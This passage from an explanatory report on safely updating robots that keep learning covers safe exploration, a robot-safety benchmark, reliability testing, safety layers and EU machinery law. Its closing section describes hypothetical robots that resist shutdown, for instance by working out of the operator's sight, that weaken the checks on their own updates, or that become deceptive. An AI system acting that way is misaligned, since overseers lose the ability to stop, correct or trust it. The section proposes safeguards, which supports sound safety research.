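The limit also applies to an average. Without discounting, a budget of 0.1 allows one collision in every ten attempts, or ten collisions in one attempt and none in the next 99. *Physical AI* notes that common methods based on this formula don't guarantee that any particular attempt is safe. Discounting weakens the limit further in long tasks. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start.

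Many methods aim to keep the robot's harm within the limit only by the end of training. Wendl and colleagues want the robot to stay within it during training too. Their robot starts with a cautious policy, learned in simulation or from earlier recordings, and tries out a bolder one. Before each move, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if it made the move and then returned to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 1, the harm so far is 0.4 and the forecast is 0.7, the total is 1.1, so the robot doesn't make the move.

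The forecast comes from several networks trained to predict how the robot will respond. Where their predictions differ, the system raises its estimate of harm. As new data bring the predictions closer together, the robot can try more.

The researchers tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal, making 60 control decisions a second. On average over five runs, the car ended up with about twice the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the harm limit throughout training.

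This is good evidence that a robot can improve on real hardware without an accident-prone phase, at least on a small task with hazards that are easy to define. The mathematical guarantee depends on conditions that may not hold in an unfamiliar kitchen. The cautious policy must already be safe there, and the robot's surroundings must respond smoothly to its movements, which is doubtful when a hard finger hits a plate. The networks must also be uncertain wherever their predictions could be wrong. If none of them was trained on greasy handles, they may all wrongly predict a firm grip.

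Vignola, Lee and colleagues (*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) require the robot's behaviour to stay within the limits under each of several possible models of how the robot will respond. They also tested their method on real hardware. Their guarantee has similar conditions, and the method could fail if the real world behaves unlike any of the models.

Caution also slows learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety layer that has supported real-world training in robot air hockey but hampers exploration, especially early on. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a robot should stop exploring if no experiment is safe enough to try. This is sensible, but it means the robot won't learn from the situations it understands least.

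### Robots that succeed unsafely

Most robot foundation models learn to complete tasks without any explicit limit on harm. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences by adding safety rules to two existing sets of simulated tasks. The rules cover eight kinds of problem. For example, a robot breaks a rule if it presses with more than 200 newtons, moves a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres, or tilts what it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. The researchers drop a rule when a task requires breaking it, such as the tilt rule for putting a bottle in a wine rack.

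They tested 24 policies. All fifteen that succeeded in more than 90 percent of tabletop tasks still broke a rule in 18 to 28 percent of attempts. In the kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of successful attempts broke a rule. The table shows four of the results.

| Policy | Tasks | Success | Attempts with no rule broken | Successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Tabletop | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17% |
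| GR00T-N1.7 | Tabletop | 94.2% | 72.0% | 25% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | Kitchen | 43.1% | 52.0% | 46% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46% |

Xiaomi's policy succeeded almost twice as often as GigaWorld's in the kitchen but was no safer. A company that tracked only success would see a large improvement and miss that safety had not improved.

The rules are strict enough that nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres counts as a violation, so breaking one doesn't mean that anyone would get hurt. The simulated rooms also contain no people. On one kitchen task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule, so the task or the rule may be flawed. Contact forces in simulation are also inaccurate. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe, which is consistent with a true share of 6 to 34 percent.

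Training for success by trial and error didn't clearly make the policies less safe. Two of the tabletop policies had practised with reinforcement learning, and they followed the rules in 76.4 and 78.2 percent of attempts, well within the range of the other policies. Further training can improve safety. Fan and colleagues collected 1,600 attempts by one policy and made 607 pairs in which both attempts started from the same position and succeeded, but only one was safe. Training the policy to prefer the safe attempt raised the share of safe attempts from 85.0 to 90.8 percent on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent.

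Other tests cover dangers that these rules leave out. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks, some of which require the robot to avoid a moving human hand or refuse a dangerous instruction. Varied training made the robots' movements safer, but the robots often failed the tasks. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts hazards into 13 categories, from excessive force to instructions that hijack the robot, and tests for them in 66 scenarios. All of these results apply to the version of the policy that was tested, and a robot that keeps learning will soon be running a different version.

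### Thirty thousand hours without a failure

A few hundred trials can reveal common faults but say little about rare ones. If failures happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is:

chance of no failure in T hours = e^(−T ÷ m)

A robot that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has only a 5 percent chance of running for 30,000 hours without a failure. If a robot does run that long without failing, its makers can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 hours on average. Showing any other average time between failures with the same confidence also takes a failure-free test about three times as long as that average.

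| Target: fewer than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Robots needed to finish in a day | Time for 96 robots at 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 | 1.6 days |
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 1,250 | 16 days |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 125,000 | 4.3 years |

One failure in 10,000 hours is a modest target. A robot that just met it would fail about 47 times in a waking lifetime of work, which is acceptable if it drops a sock each time but not if it crushes someone's finger. Even a robot ten times better than the target, failing only once in 100,000 hours, would have a 26 percent chance of at least one failure during the test. A single failure raises the required testing time to about 47,000 hours.

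If the policy changes every day, 1,250 robots would have to spend the whole day testing each version, and that version would be out of date by the time they finished. AgiBot's 96 robots performed best when their policy was updated roughly every 20 minutes. Testing one of those versions to the 10,000-hour standard would take the same fleet 16 days, more than a thousand times the interval between updates. For dangerous work, testing could therefore limit the pace of improvement much more than learning does.

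Developers could save most of this testing time by showing that an update changes very little. Suppose a new policy behaves differently in only 1 percent of working hours, and the developers accept one extra failure in 10,000 working hours. That allows one failure per 100 affected hours, so 300 failure-free hours in those situations would be enough.

It is hard to tell which situations an update affects. Learning to handle wine glasses may slightly change how the robot holds a knife. A different movement early in a task can also put the robot in situations it never met under the old policy. Even an unchanged policy can do worse on a second robot of the same design, as the joystick experiment showed. Zhou and colleagues therefore say developers should recheck the whole combination of policy, sensors, motors and backup controls before they reuse old evidence.

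The risks of successive updates also add up. Zhou and colleagues give this upper limit:

chance of at least one harmful event in K rounds ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

Each δ is the upper limit on the chance of a harmful event in one round of learning. If δ is 0.1 percent and the robot has one round a day, the limit for a year is 36.5 percent. To keep the yearly limit below 5 percent, δ must be below about 1 in 7,300.

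Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe policy will pass by chance. If a developer tests 20 unsafe versions and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass.

### Keeping a bad update away from people

Engineers can separate the part of the robot that learns from the part that protects people. *Physical AI* describes an arrangement in which the policy generates a movement and a safety layer on the robot allows or blocks it. The layer can block a movement if a joint is near its limit, the force is too high or the connection to a remote computer has been lost. If the layer stays fixed, much of the evidence about how it works remains useful after the policy changes.

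A frozen layer still misses some hazards. Fan and colleagues found that excessive force in the tabletop tasks typically lasted one control step and came with little warning, so a layer that responds only to a high reading may act too late. Making the arm softer before it touches anything helps, because a small error in position then causes less force, as with the egg. Tilted or displaced objects usually stay that way for dozens of steps, which gives the layer more time to react.

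A safety layer can also hide a worsening policy, because the robot still looks safe as the layer overrides the policy more often. Zhou and colleagues recommend logging both the movement the policy proposed and the one the robot made. The logs should also include every human intervention, or an operator's help will look like the robot's own good behaviour. Logs can't prevent the first accident, but investigators can use them to find which version of the policy caused it and which other robots are running that version.

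Staged updates limit how many people a fault can reach. If 100 robots run a new policy for a day before the rest receive it, they gather 2,400 hours of experience. That gives a 95 percent chance of revealing any fault that appears at least once in 800 hours. Rarer faults will often go undetected, and a problem that arises only in homes with dogs won't appear if none of the first 100 homes has a dog.

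Rollback, or returning a robot to an earlier policy, is a quick fix when the new weights are the only problem. If a gear has worn down or the floor has been polished smooth, rollback can't reverse that, and the old policy may be unsafe under the new conditions. A robot could also drop a patient if it switches policies while lifting them, so engineers have to make sure the earlier policy can take over from the robot's current position.

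Developers can also have a separate test fleet do most of the learning. Robots at work record their mistakes, and the test fleet uses those records for practice. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between accepting an update as the basis for further learning and releasing it for physical use. A test fleet could accept a new policy every 20 minutes while customers' robots received one a month, but customers would then wait longer for repairs to known faults.

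A frozen layer seems the best foundation because it needs less retesting than a policy that changes every day. But it can enforce only the limits its designers specified. A limit on force won't stop a robot from gently putting bleach in a drinking cup, so the policy still needs staged release and testing.

### What European law requires

EU law already addresses machines that change after sale. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, replaces a 2006 directive. It uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for the way machines change as they learn. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories of machinery need an assessment by an independent body. One category covers safety components whose behaviour evolves fully or partly through machine learning.

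That category covers how a machine keeps people safe. It would include a network that detects a person and stops the arm, but apparently not one that only learns to fold shirts. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the safety layer fixed.

The testing company Intertek (2025) points out, however, that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, and warns that the term covers more than many engineers might assume. If it includes networks that learned before sale and then stopped, manufacturers can't avoid an independent assessment by freezing them.

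Some duties apply to the learning machine as a whole. CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, explains that the risk assessment must cover how the machine will behave after sale, including where it will move and what tasks it will do. Software that performs a safety function must record data whenever it makes a decision. The Regulation also requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times, and it forbids changes to safety settings that could create a hazard, including changes made during a learning phase.

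An update can create new duties if it counts as a "substantial modification". The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that whoever modifies a machine must assess the risk. The Regulation's definition covers physical or digital changes that the manufacturer did not plan and that make the machine dangerous enough to need new protective measures. Learning within planned limits would therefore not normally count.

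The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns later.

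In July 2026, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus changed how the AI Act applies to robots. The law firm Cooley says most of the Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add the relevant health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Eurogip, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, gives the deadline as 2 August 2028. It says manufacturers should, in principle, no longer need separate assessments of an AI safety component and the whole machine.

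The requirements that the Commission must carry over include the rule on feedback loops and those on logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They don't include Article 43, so the machinery law's definition will presumably determine when learning requires a new assessment.

Social Europe criticises the change because a failure in AI that protects workers can kill or seriously injure them. The amendments move the protection to another law rather than abolish it, and other products with built-in AI also have until August 2028 to comply. But for about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, its general rules will apply without the extra AI requirements. The strength of those requirements will depend on what the Commission writes.

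Technical standards have to supply many of the details, and humanoids need some standards of their own. Cutting the power is a common way to stop a dangerous machine, but a two-legged robot without power falls over. In 2025, the international standards body ISO was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

### Rules for a model that is never finished

Patel argues that continual learning undermines rules built around a finished model. Many proposals for regulating AI assume that a developer trains a model, tests it and then releases it. If the model changes every day as it learns from millions of sessions, there is no special moment between training and release. Patel thinks it is unwise to fix a safety regime now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in even a year. If governments want to check models, he suggests monthly or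 quarterly inspections.

Researchers share his concern about testing. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who warned that once models keep learning, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Billard and colleagues ask how anyone can test a robot without knowing in advance what it will encounter and what it will learn from the experience.

Quarterly inspections alone wouldn't be enough for a robot that updates daily. It would go through about 90 policies between visits, and the inspector would test only the last one. The inspector would also need to examine how the company produces, tests and withdraws its updates.

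Lawmakers can require a working stop control, records of every update and a named company responsible for accidents, whether robots learn daily or yearly. These rules don't depend on a particular design of AI, which is a good argument for introducing them now. EU law already includes some of these duties. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices with AI get certain future changes approved in advance. A regulator could similarly approve a range of learning for a robot, such as new objects up to a certain weight, and require a new assessment for anything outside it.

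Patel's other predictions make delaying regulation look riskier. He expects companies that deploy a model early to gain an advantage by learning from its use, and he thinks this will push them to release their best models sooner. A robot company under that pressure would be tempted to shorten its tests. His argument for delay is strong against a law that sets one test for one finished model, but much weaker against rules on updates. Periodic inspections would themselves be a form of regulation.

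### Losing control of the learner

The hazards described so far don't require advanced intelligence. A robot that presses too hard or forgets to slow down can injure someone today. A more speculative worry is that robots could improve themselves in ways people can't follow, or resist attempts to stop them.

Zhou and colleagues define physical recursive self-improvement as a process in which a robot uses its experience to improve both its skills and its method of learning, so that each round of improvement works better than the last. They find that no system they surveyed has demonstrated it. On their scale from 0 to 5, a system stays at level 0 if it relies on people's corrections or labels for the changes it keeps. That would put the laundry robot and AgiBot's fleet at level 0, since people judged every attempt.

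A robot trained with an ordinary reward could learn to resist being stopped, even without understanding what the stop button is for. If it loses points whenever someone presses the button, training may favour behaviour that makes a press less likely, such as working where the operator can't see it. Researchers have proposed ways to reduce this incentive, including methods that keep interruptions from influencing what a system learns. Zhou and colleagues add that a stop signal has to reach the robot and take effect in time.

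Another danger is that a learner able to change the checks on its own updates might gradually start to approve anything that passes a weakened test, while the physical risk grows. Zhou and colleagues propose an independent evaluator whose tests the learner can't read or modify. Patel notes that most current alignment methods, which aim to make AI behave as people intend, are designed for models whose weights no longer change. He knows of little research on keeping a model from becoming deceptive as it continues to learn.

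These concerns deserve research before robots can improve their own learning methods, but they shouldn't displace work on grip force and faulty updates. Engineers could already run some tests, such as interrupting a robot at random during practice and checking whether, after several updates, it starts to behave differently when someone is close enough to press the stop button.
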